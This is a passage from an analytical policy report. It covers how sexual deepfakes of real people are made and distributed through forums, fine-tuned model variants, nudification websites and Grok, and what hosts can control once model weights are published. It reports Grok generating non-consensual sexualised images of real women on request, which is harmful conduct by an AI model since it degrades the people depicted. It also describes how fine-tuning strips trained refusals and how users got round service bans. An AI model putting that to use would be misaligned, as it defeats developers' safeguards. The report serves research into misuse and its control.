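The third obstacle was hardware. A moderator advised beginners to get a graphics processor with at least 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory, because memory limits the size of the model it can run. Some members could not afford one and used free computing time from Google instead. In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on that service. Members shared ways round the ban, but some still reported interruptions more than a year later. Han and colleagues judge that such policy changes significantly raise the cost of the abuse but don't end it. This is an exception to the access ratchet. Although nobody could take back the software, Google could change the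 rules for the many people who ran it on Google's computers.

Members who did not want to deal with the remaining obstacles could pay for videos instead. The average advertised price was $87.50 per video, with a range of $1 to $1,500. These prices are only a rough measure of what buyers would spend to avoid the obstacles, because just 58 posts stated usable prices and most negotiation happened in private. Moderators warned that videos priced under about $50 would be of poor quality.

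Very few of the forum's members made videos. Only 1,880 of around 611,000 accounts had uploaded one, and 657 of those were responsible for over 95% of the collection. One seller replied to 531 requests. Many of the other members presumably came just to watch, so these figures don't show that technical obstacles stopped them from making videos. The site's videos had received more than 1.5 billion views by November 2023, which shows that a few hundred people with the right skills can supply a very large audience.

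### Downloading someone else's fine-tuning

A user who wants still images can avoid much of this work by downloading a model already fine-tuned to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 such models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

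About 80% of these variants used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on for some layers. If a layer's weights form a square table *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The user trains only *B* and *A*, which hold 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the user trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many. The add-on is a small file, and anyone who has the original model can use it.

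LoRA, a method for cheap fine-tuning, illustrates what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can cause harm together. LoRA produces no pictures by itself, and a general image model cannot reliably reproduce a private individual's face, but someone who has both can fine-tune the model to generate pictures of a neighbour.

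According to tutorials and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read, making a variant took as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They describe this as widely accessible on consumer computers, but they may understate the requirements. The 15-minute figure comes from an online video advertising how easy the process is, and some of the most popular variants used around 200 photographs.

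As on MrDeepFakes, a small group contributed most of the material. Only 2,804 people had uploaded a celebrity variant, and half of them had uploaded one, while a single user had uploaded 975. There were more than 5,000 downloads for every uploader. Hardly anyone did it for money on the site, where tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500.

The download count is a poor measure of the number of misusers. One person may download hundreds of variants, and someone who downloads one may never get it to run or may make thousands of pictures with it. The purpose of the variants is also uncertain. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. In a closer examination of 2,083 deepfake variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any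 images to test the variants.

Their data suggest that a single release can increase the number of celebrity variants. New ones jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs published the weights of Flux, an image model that was better than earlier open ones and suited to cheap fine-tuning. By December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs in their sample from Civitai depicted identifiable people. The timing is consistent with an effect of the release, but the data can't show how many of these uploaders would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people, according to an update to the university's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

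### Requesters and providers on 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about who runs the models. It examines a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request sexual images of real people and others make them. The study draws on 3,661 archived threads collected from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files.

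The researchers used one program to discard images that were not sexual and a commercial detector to pick out AI-generated images from the rest. The detector could miss real photographs in which only the clothing had been replaced, so they trained another program to find these. Together the programs identified 15,902 images. The researchers also checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos they had. The total was 24,105 items, or almost 590 a day.

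The program that identifies altered photographs is the least certain part of this process. The researchers had only 206 images to develop it and tested it on 42 of them, so its perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy. But it contributed only 2,363 items, so its false alarms could have inflated the total by at most about 10%.

Most of the material came from models with published weights. The commercial detector also estimates which model produced a file, and Cui and colleagues used its top estimate. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images (42.7% in the paper's abstract) and Flux for another 15.3%. Two open video models, Wan and Hunyuan, accounted for 66.5% and 7.3% of the videos. If the estimates are right, these four families produced about 64% of all the items that the researchers tried to trace, which excluded the altered photographs because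 the detector is unreliable on those.

These figures show which model was used, but not whose computer it ran on. Wan is also available through a paid API, and a website can run Stable Diffusion for its customers, so some of the items may have come from hosted services, including the nudification services that users linked to in the threads. The figures support the claim that published models produced most of this material, but they don't show that most of the people who posted it had installed anything.

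The researchers identified 16,876 requests. A typical request was an ordinary photograph with a short description of what the requester wanted. Three quarters concerned people who were not celebrities. To find out how many requests succeeded, they used face recognition to search each request's thread for a sexual image or video of the same person. They found one for 3,814 requests, or 22.6%. The rate was 25.2% for celebrities and 21.7% for everyone else.

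More than nine in ten posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody can say how many people made the 24,105 items. Cui and colleagues could track only the users who posted under a name. Of these, 61 posted at least five items each, and together they posted 4,981, or 20.7% of the total. The most productive posted 780, about 19 a day, and the top ten made almost two thirds of what the 61 produced. Production could be more concentrated than these figures suggest if the same people also posted anonymously, or less concentrated if the other four fifths came from thousands of occasional makers.

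The division between requesters and providers shows that many people who want these images still don't make them. The best open models were free to download and guides were easy to find, yet people posted around 400 requests a day, most of which got no visible answer. For these requesters, a provider does roughly what a hosted service does, though slowly and unreliably. They can get images without a graphics processor or any skill, but only if a stranger agrees to help. Some providers accepted only certain kinds of target, and some said they were more likely to help if the requester revealed the woman's name and how he knew her.

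It is less clear why the requesters did not make the images themselves. Cui and colleagues say the requesters generally lacked the expertise, but did not ask them. Some may have had the skill but no suitable computer. Others may have preferred to have a stranger do it for free, or enjoyed the attention. Prolific named providers had started all five of the threads with the most requests, which suggests that a visible provider creates some of the demand.

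The response rate is also uncertain. Face recognition fails when a face is unclear, and outsiders can't see what a provider sends in a private message, so Cui and colleagues believe the true rate is higher. The measured rate could also be too high, because a picture of a celebrity that someone posted unprompted could count as the answer to a request. The figures leave out people who run a model at home and never post, so they would look the same even if published weights had enabled a million people to make such images privately.

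Providers also help others become providers. Of the 61 prolific named users, 17 gave practical advice in the threads, for instance about hardware. The researchers also found links to two guides, one for images and one for video, that took beginners from installation to finished output and required no background in machine learning. The video guide was a general tutorial unrelated to sexual content.

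### Fewer photographs, easier software, cheaper hardware

The studies cover seven years and several different tasks, which makes it hard to draw a single line through them.

| Year | Task | Photographs of the person | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Face-swap video with an app | Around 250 for most apps | Not stated | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2020 | New portraits of one person | A few hundred | One graphics processor for less than a day | Tully and Foster |
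| 2023 | Realistic face-swap video | 3,000 to 15,000 | At least 11 or 12 GB of graphics memory advised | Han and colleagues |
| 2025 | Fine-tuned variant for still images | As few as 20 | 24 GB for 15 minutes | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 2026 | Still image | One | 8 GB | Cui and colleagues |
| 2026 | Video of a few seconds | One | 24 GB | Cui and colleagues |

The number of photographs needed has fallen the most. The high figure for 2023 reflects the standards of people who wanted realistic video, and members of the same forum were already discussing programs said to need only one picture. Han and colleagues found that members liked these programs for simple scenes but complained about them for complicated ones. By 2026 an open model could produce an altered image or a short video from a single photograph.

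Needing fewer pictures of the target matters most for people who are not famous. When a maker needed hundreds of pictures, celebrities were the easiest targets, and ready-made variants still make them easier to depict. On the 4chan board, the version of Stable Diffusion with the most shared variants accounted for 36% of the celebrity images and 18% of the others. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of all items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, and they attribute the change partly to falling technical barriers. Some of the difference must come from the choice of websites, because MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities and Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with a celebrity tag, while the 4chan board had no such rule.

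The software has also become easier to use, though the evidence is less exact. In 2019 the code deterred most amateurs. The 2026 image guide begins with a graphical interface and covers where to find variants made by others. No study has timed beginners using both, so nobody knows how many hours the newer software saves.

Hardware requirements depend on the task. Still images need 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, about a fiftieth of what the compressed Llama 3.1 405B needs, so findings about deepfakes don't carry over to the largest language models. Video needs more memory. Cui and colleagues consider 24 gigabytes out of reach for many users and think this helps explain why images still outnumber videos on the board, though Hawkins and colleagues called the same amount widely accessible. Generation has become faster even where memory needs haven't fallen, and much of the video guide is about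 cutting the time for one clip from 50 minutes to 5 on consumer hardware. Someone without such hardware has to rent it, ask a provider, or use a website.

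## How hosted services remove the remaining barriers

Someone who makes fake pictures on a website pays for a small share of the operator's computing power, software and experience. The operator has rented the graphics processors, installed everything, tried several models and kept the one that gave the best results. The customer may never find out which model it was, and may not even have to describe the picture, because the operator can put the most common requests on buttons.

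These costs still exist, but the operator spreads them over all the customers, so a service can be cheap only if it has plenty of them. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $30,000 building a website that offers Darkroom, and each picture uses one cent's worth of processor time. If the company sells a million pictures, each costs it an average of four cents. If it sells only 10,000, each costs $3.01.

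For the customer, the fixed cost *F* falls from ten hours of installing and learning to a minute or two of signing up, and the cost per item *c* becomes the price the website charges. Customers also share the hardware, so it sits idle less. The man who forged twenty pictures at home needed his graphics processor for five hours, whereas an operator can keep one running day and night. On a website, the forger would still have to find a photograph of the candidate and pay.

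### Generated faces and DeepNude

Long after the method for generating faces became public, websites that gave anyone a generated face at a click removed nearly all of the effort involved. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the faces also fitted easily into an existing kind of deception. People who ran false accounts already needed profile pictures and often took them from real people. Generated faces kept suspicious readers from finding the original with a reverse image search, because there was no original to find.

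Someone who wants to humiliate a particular person needs an image of that person rather than a random face. DeepNude, a program released in June 2019, was made to produce such images. According to Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator*, its creator took pix2pix, an open-source image algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley, and trained it on about 10,000 nude photographs of women. His customers only had to load a photograph of a clothed woman to get a nude image in about 30 seconds. The free version added a large watermark, while the $50 version added only a "fake" stamp that was easy to crop out. Ding and colleagues put the number of active users at more than 95,000. The creator withdrew the program after four days because he thought people were too likely to misuse it, but he acknowledged that copies would continue to circulate.

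DeepNude is an imperfect example of hosting, because customers downloaded it and ran it on their own computers. They didn't need to train a model or have the skill to do so, but they still needed the hardware, and the creator could not switch off their copies. Websites soon provided the hardware too. By February 2020, Volkert and Ajder had found several "service platforms" where customers uploaded pictures and waited for the result. Some were clones of a popular undressing app. The industry was still undeveloped. Some owners made little effort to hide who they were, and one was probably a university professor in Japan. Volkert and Ajder suspected that some platforms existed to show off the technology rather than just to make money. The platforms that did not advertise pornography prohibited it in their terms, along with impersonation and harassment.

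Software can also become easy to use without hosting. In 2018 the journalist Kevin Roose made face-swap videos of himself with a free program, several hundred photographs of his own face and $85.96 of rented computing. One video took eight hours of training. Two years later Schulz (2020), in *The Deepfake iPhone Apps Are Here*, got a result he thought at least as convincing from a selfie, a free app and an old iPhone, in about ten minutes. Almost all the apps he tried did the processing on the phone, so the added ease came from packaging rather than hosting. His app could only paste faces onto a fixed list of short clips, and the result looked more like a blend of two faces than a clean swap. But the open video models of 2026 need far more memory than an ordinary phone has, so a phone user who wants their output needs someone else's computer.

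### Twenty nudification websites

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined these services as they were in July 2024. They collected names from campaign groups and from "top apps" articles on Google until no new ones turned up, which gave them 24 websites, 20 of which still worked. One researcher went through every site as a new customer would and recorded the screens, features and prices. A second did the same for half of them, and the two largely agreed. For ethical reasons the team uploaded no photographs, and it bought no subscriptions. The study therefore records what the operators advertised, which some may not have delivered.

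Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, and nine offered to put the person in a sexual scene the customer chose from a menu. Ten sites required an account only when visitors wanted to generate or buy something, and four let them start generating without one. Half the sites told customers they needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but none of them checked.

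At the cheapest paid level, an image cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites gave away a nudified image but blurred or watermarked it to make people pay. More expensive subscriptions bought priority in the queue on ten sites, faster generation on eight and better quality on seven. Customers of these sites could get faster generation by paying a little more each month, while a home user might have to buy a new graphics processor.

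At one site, human "experts" still ran the software themselves and charged $20 an image, about 65 times the average price of an automated one. Both prices are for still images of the same kind, so they are fairly comparable, but the manual price comes from a single site.

*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares the $87.50 average price of a commissioned video on MrDeepFakes with an average of 64 cents on the nudification websites, and concludes that the barriers have collapsed. The 64-cent figure is double the one in the full study, and the paper doesn't explain why. The comparison is also uneven, because the MrDeepFakes price is for a video and the other is mostly for still images. Cui and colleagues report that a clip from one series of models costs about 17 times as much as an image through an API. If nudification sites charged in the same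 proportion, a clip would cost between $5 and $11, and the commissioned video would be 8 to 17 times as expensive, rather than more than a hundred times. Even that may overstate the difference, because a generated clip lasts only a few seconds.

Five of the 20 sites also sold access through an API, at prices from $20 to $299, which let the buyer open a nudification website under another name. The $299 monthly package included a manager and a marketing plan. The buyer therefore needs neither a model nor a graphics processor to run such a service. Through these sales, several websites may be using the same model on the same computers, so a count of websites can exceed the number of independent operations.

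### Payment, hosting and customers

Nudification services depend on ordinary internet companies for much of what they do. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined the page source code of 85 sites to identify their suppliers. The table combines its findings with those of Gibson and colleagues.

| What the operator needs | Where it comes from | Number of sites | Reported by |
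|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 | Indicator |
| A simple way to sign in | Google | 53 of 85 | Indicator |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency | 17 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | PayPal | 8 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | Credit cards | 7 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| New customers | Affiliates, for 25% to 50% of the revenue they bring in | 8 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |

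Many operators will pay a quarter or more of their revenue for a new customer, which suggests that generating the pictures costs them little.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, published the most recent survey, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, in 2026. It found 181 websites where anyone could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Customers typically got one to five free images and then paid 10 to 50 cents for each further one, much as in 2024. Between December 2025 and March 2026 the sites together averaged 40.1 million visitors a month, and the largest had over 9 million.

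The growth of the business is hard to measure. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers. The total in the ISD survey is two thirds higher, but it covers five times as many sites, and the average per site is about 220,000 visitors, compared with about 700,000 in Graphika's count. ISD also included general image editors and face-swap tools that lacked safeguards, and some of the people who visited those must have wanted something harmless. Nobody outside the companies that run these sites knows how many images the sites produce.

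The traffic data show that people find the services easily. More than half of the visits to the ten largest sites were direct, and a quarter came from ordinary search results. Only 3.6% came from social networks, where the biggest sources were YouTube and X rather than specialist forums. On MrDeepFakes or 4chan, a customer had to find the community, learn its rules and wait for someone to reply. Gibson and colleagues say that some of the websites deliver an image in barely 15 seconds.

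Customers of hosted services still risk getting caught, *R*, though many probably feel safe. Most sites take cryptocurrency and a few don't ask for an account. ISD followed the payments on 28 sites and found that even card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the sites. But the customer has sent the operator a photograph of the victim, often from a Google account. Only one of the 17 sites where Gibson and colleagues could open an account let them delete it, and they found no information on what happened to the uploaded photographs.

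### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

A customer of a nudification service has to find a photograph of the victim and, if he wants other people to see the result, post it himself. Grok handled both steps for users of X. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes a one-click image-editing feature that X introduced in late December 2025. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to take off her clothes or put her in a bikini, and it would post the altered picture publicly. They didn't need to pay, install anything or save the photograph.

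In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of The New York Times counted the images Grok posted on X, using data from a company that collects posts on the site. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

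Publicity probably explains part of this jump, since Grok was no cheaper to use on 31 December than on the day before. But Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the editing feature had launched only on 29 December, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the jump came from Musk's posts and how much from the new feature.

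The journalists ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, which they call a conservative estimate.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, made a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Using an AI tool to help, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have made about three million sexualised images over the period, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children,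 which implies about 23,000 in total.

With such a large sample, chance would move the 65% by less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 pictures. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In both cases, mistakes by the AI tool could matter more than chance.

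The CCDH's definition explains much of the difference between the two totals. It covered men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH did not look at what users had typed, so it could not tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. It also did not report how many of the people shown had consented, as AFP noted in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

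A third count, by ISD, was less than a quarter of the number of images in the New York Times estimate, although it covered five months. ISD searched X for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found about 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, mostly from the weeks around New Year. The search may have missed requests in other words or languages, and it would not have caught people who used the editing button without posting a request. The number of abusive images is therefore quite uncertain, but all three methods suggest hundreds of thousands of attempts or more.

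### Grok and 4chan compared

The 4chan board gives a rough idea of what people produce when they depend on volunteers, most of whom probably run published models.

| | 4chan board | Grok, New York Times estimate | Grok, CCDH estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 8 March 2026 | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Items | 24,105 | 1.8 million | 3 million |
| Items per day | 588 | 200,000 | 273,000 |
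| What counted | Sexually explicit images, and nearly all videos | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |

At 190 images a minute, Grok needed just over two hours to match the board's 41-day output. It made 340 or 464 times as many images per day as the board, depending on the estimate.

The two sets of figures count different things, so they don't show that hosting multiplies misuse by 340 or 464. The CCDH's total includes pictures of women in bikinis, which Cui and colleagues would have discarded unless their filter judged them sexually explicit. Cui and colleagues also counted videos, which take more work to make than pictures. Both sets of figures leave out private use, which for Grok includes whatever users made in its separate app and on its website.

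Grok's image editing also had a much larger potential audience than the 4chan board. X is one of the world's largest social networks, and on 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in its history. If 400 times as many people saw Grok's image editing as visited the board, the volume per person would be about the same, and hosting would not have made anyone more likely to create such images. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. But the size of the audience was partly a result of hosting, because a company can put a button in front of everyone who uses its social network, whereas people who want to run published weights have to find them.

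Public posting could also have increased the number of images. Grok's pictures often appeared under the woman's own post, where other users could see them and ask for something worse. ISD found threads in which the requests became increasingly vulgar. Some men may have used Grok to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, a purpose that software on their own computers would not have served as well. A fair test of hosting would give similar people the same model, some through a website and others as a download, and forbid both groups to post the results. Nobody has run such a test with sexual images.

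The two groups of users also overlapped. People in the 4chan threads linked to web services including Grok, Meta AI and nudification sites, and some of the links seemed to be advertisements.

### When a service runs published weights

A nudification website may be little more than a published model with a payment page. If so, its customers count towards the effect of publication as well as hosting, although all these comparisons treat the two as alternatives.

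Most researchers believe the sites work this way. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), an earlier paper by Ding and Suresh, says that more than 200 nudification services build on open-source models. ISD says that such tools typically use Stable Diffusion or Flux. Gibson and colleagues report that many of the sites they examined themselves mention open-source models.

The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Ding and colleagues say they know of no study tracing nudification services to their underlying models, and that the sites don't name the models they use. An operator's claims about his technology are also advertising. It is still reasonable to guess that most sites run published weights, because a suitable model is free to download and training one is expensive. DeepNude's creator named his source, but his case supports only a weaker version of the claim. He used published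 code but collected the photographs and trained the model himself.

If the guess is right, it makes no sense to divide the harm into a share from the release and a share from the hosting. Suppose 1,000 people make sexual images at home with a published model and 99,000 others use websites that run the same model. If the developer had never released the weights, and nobody had a substitute, none of the 100,000 would have made any images. If the websites had never opened, and their customers had not learned to run the model themselves, 99,000 would have made none. The two effects add up to 199,000 people, not 100,000, because the website customers needed both the release and the host and so are counted twice. Williams's asbestos mines raise a similar problem, in which each contributor can blame the others.

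Grok is the best evidence that a hosted model can cause this harm without anyone publishing weights, if its host permits the use or fails to prevent it. xAI ran its own closed model, and in nine days Grok posted more sexualised pictures on X than The New York Times and the experts it consulted knew of in the collections of other deepfake websites. Ding and colleagues also cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

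xAI's case shows that hosted misuse doesn't always originate in a release, but published models still contribute to other hosted misuse. xAI had its own model and could decide what to allow, and in January it restricted the feature on X. Most people who run nudification websites can't afford to train a competitive image model, and a closed developer that enforced its rules would not sell them access for this purpose. Published weights let them host one anyway. A release can therefore increase misuse even if hardly anyone installs the model at home, because one person with a server and a payment page can offer it to everyone else.

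## What a host can block or withdraw, and what a publisher cannot

xAI could restrict Grok in January 2026 because every request passed through its own computers. A laboratory that has published its weights has no such place to intervene, because its users' requests never reach it.

### Seven controls

Suppose the laboratory that built Darkroom had kept the weights and offered the model only on its website. The man with a grudge asks the site for a picture of the council candidate taking cash. The laboratory may have trained Darkroom to refuse such requests, or a separate program may screen the request first and block it. If he gets past both, another program can check the picture before he sees it, or add a watermark that helps others recognise it as a fake.

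To get this far, he had to open an account and pay by card. The laboratory can limit each account to five pictures a day, record his requests, and close his account when it finds out what he is doing. If many people misuse Darkroom in the same way, the laboratory can retrain the model or switch it off.

| Control | What the host does | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | Trains the model to decline, or checks requests with a separate program | The training, until someone removes it |
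| Filtering outputs | Inspects or watermarks each result before delivery | Nothing the user can't leave out |
| Checking identity or payment | Asks for an account, a card or proof of identity | Nothing, since anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Limiting volume | Caps the number of requests | Only the limits of the user's hardware |
| Logging | Records requests and results | No records that reach the developer |
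| Banning accounts | Cuts off a customer | No account to close |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | Replaces it or switches it off for everyone | A new version that users can ignore |

A company that hosts someone else's published model can apply all of these controls to its own customers. But a customer it turns away can go to a less strict host or download the weights.

Some controls are weak without others. A cap of five pictures a day would delay the forger's last picture until the fourth day, unless he can open four accounts, so a cap on volume needs a check on identity, as does a ban. Logging prevents nothing if nobody reads the logs, but it can help the host take legal action later. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. If he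 had run a published model at home, its developer would normally have had no record of him.

### Why users can remove trained refusals

Developers generally build a model's abilities by training it on an enormous amount of data, then train it much more briefly to decline certain requests. The second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in the first stage intact. Anyone who has the weights can therefore train the model a little further to comply with those requests.

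Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. A wedding photographer who fine-tunes Darkroom on bridal portraits might unintentionally end up with a model that refuses less often.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable with "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these methods only hide it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them.

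Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far more strongly than models that developers patch afterwards, and they do just as well on unrelated tasks. However, filtering protects only against people who can't supply the missing material. The developers of Wan reported that they had filtered all inappropriate content out of its training data, but Cui and colleagues still attributed two thirds of the videos on the 4chan board to it. They note that users can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content. Since pornography is easy to find, these users needed little more than some extra training to get around the filtering.

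### Withdrawing a hosted model and deleting a published one

A host can withdraw a model completely, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the department cited a possible way round the safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

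The withdrawal worked, but it was far broader than the order required. Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers if it had been able to check nationality reliably.

The day after the order, Z.ai published the weights of the model GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that businesses anywhere could download it and run it on their own hardware. If someone had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, Z.ai could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it. People who wanted to exploit the weakness would have kept the old version.

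A developer can still use a host's controls before it publishes a model's weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test a later model, GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the testers had found a serious problem, Z.ai could have withheld the weights.

Websites that store published models can delete them, but often somebody has already made a copy. Cui and colleagues collected links to 1,451 fine-tuned models described as sexual, which people had shared on the 4chan board or in guides linked from it. Almost all the links led to one archive. Of the models there, 63% (roughly 900) had been deleted from their original site at least once, and all of these were still available for download.

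We can't infer from the 63% figure what share of deleted models survive, because the archive specialises in models that other sites have removed, and a model that disappeared completely would not appear in the sample. Better evidence comes from Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to a 404 Media report that Ding and colleagues cite. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai. If the ban covered largely the same models, most were not in the batch uploaded to Hugging Face, though people may have kept them elsewhere. Deletion probably makes models harder for casual users to find, even if determined users can still get them.

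### What the restrictions on Grok achieved

X restricted Grok in two stages. In the first, on 9 January 2026, it began requiring a paid subscription to generate or edit images on the social network, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Subscribers could still ask for the same pictures as before. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", Fortune (2026) reported. People who did not want to pay could still use the separate Grok app for free.

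On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also promised that it and xAI would block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. Harrison Dupré includes the announcement in a timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images of Women*.

The changes had a large effect on what Grok posted publicly. The European organisation AI Forensics sampled these images and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing between 25 December and 1 January, but fewer than 10% did by 13 and 14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*). It also found that verified users, roughly the subscribers, made 22% of the images before the payment rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

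If verified users kept making as many images as before, these percentages imply that the total fell to roughly 22% of its earlier level. If the share showing minimal clothing also fell from 50% to 10%, the number of such images fell to about 4% of its earlier level (0.22 × 10/50). Public outrage and fading novelty may explain part of the fall. The effects of the two restrictions also cannot be separated, because X announced the second while AI Forensics was still collecting its last sample and may have introduced some of the measures earlier.

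The model remained much less restricted outside X. Journalists found on 15 January that the Grok app and website still produced realistic nude images of real people, even in the UK. Four days later, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Euronews (2026) reported. That finding alone doesn't establish how many of the people depicted were real or had not consented.

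Nine Reuters reporters ran a more direct test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, chance could account for the difference between the two rounds.

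The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. All three refused every time, so blocking these requests was technically possible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so their figures don't show how Grok would have handled such requests.

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website. The deepfakes disappeared shortly after WIRED asked the companies about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A host that can remove material this quickly could have removed it earlier if it had been looking for it.

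### Unwilling hosts and stolen accounts

These controls work only if the operator wants to use them. A nudification service has no reason to refuse the requests it was set up to fulfil. Larger companies can also be reluctant to act. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch reported a post on X that promoted tools for undressing "your neighbor or a girl you know", and X replied that the post did not break its rules.

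In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's images. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*) and built its "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). If the allegations are true, xAI had controls that it chose not to use fully for commercial reasons.

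Other companies can pressure a reluctant host. Ding and colleagues cite an April 2026 NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the sexualised images. Apple has no such power over someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

Even when a host is willing to act, misusers can get in through other people's accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil action alleging that a group had used stolen customer credentials to access its image-generation service and had resold that access. In such a case, the identity check leads to the customer whose credentials were stolen, not to the people who bought the access. But the host can cancel the stolen credentials once it notices, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the weights.

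### What happened when MrDeepFakes closed

Controls on communities have also had mixed results. MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. One might have expected the two events to discourage people from making sexual deepfakes.

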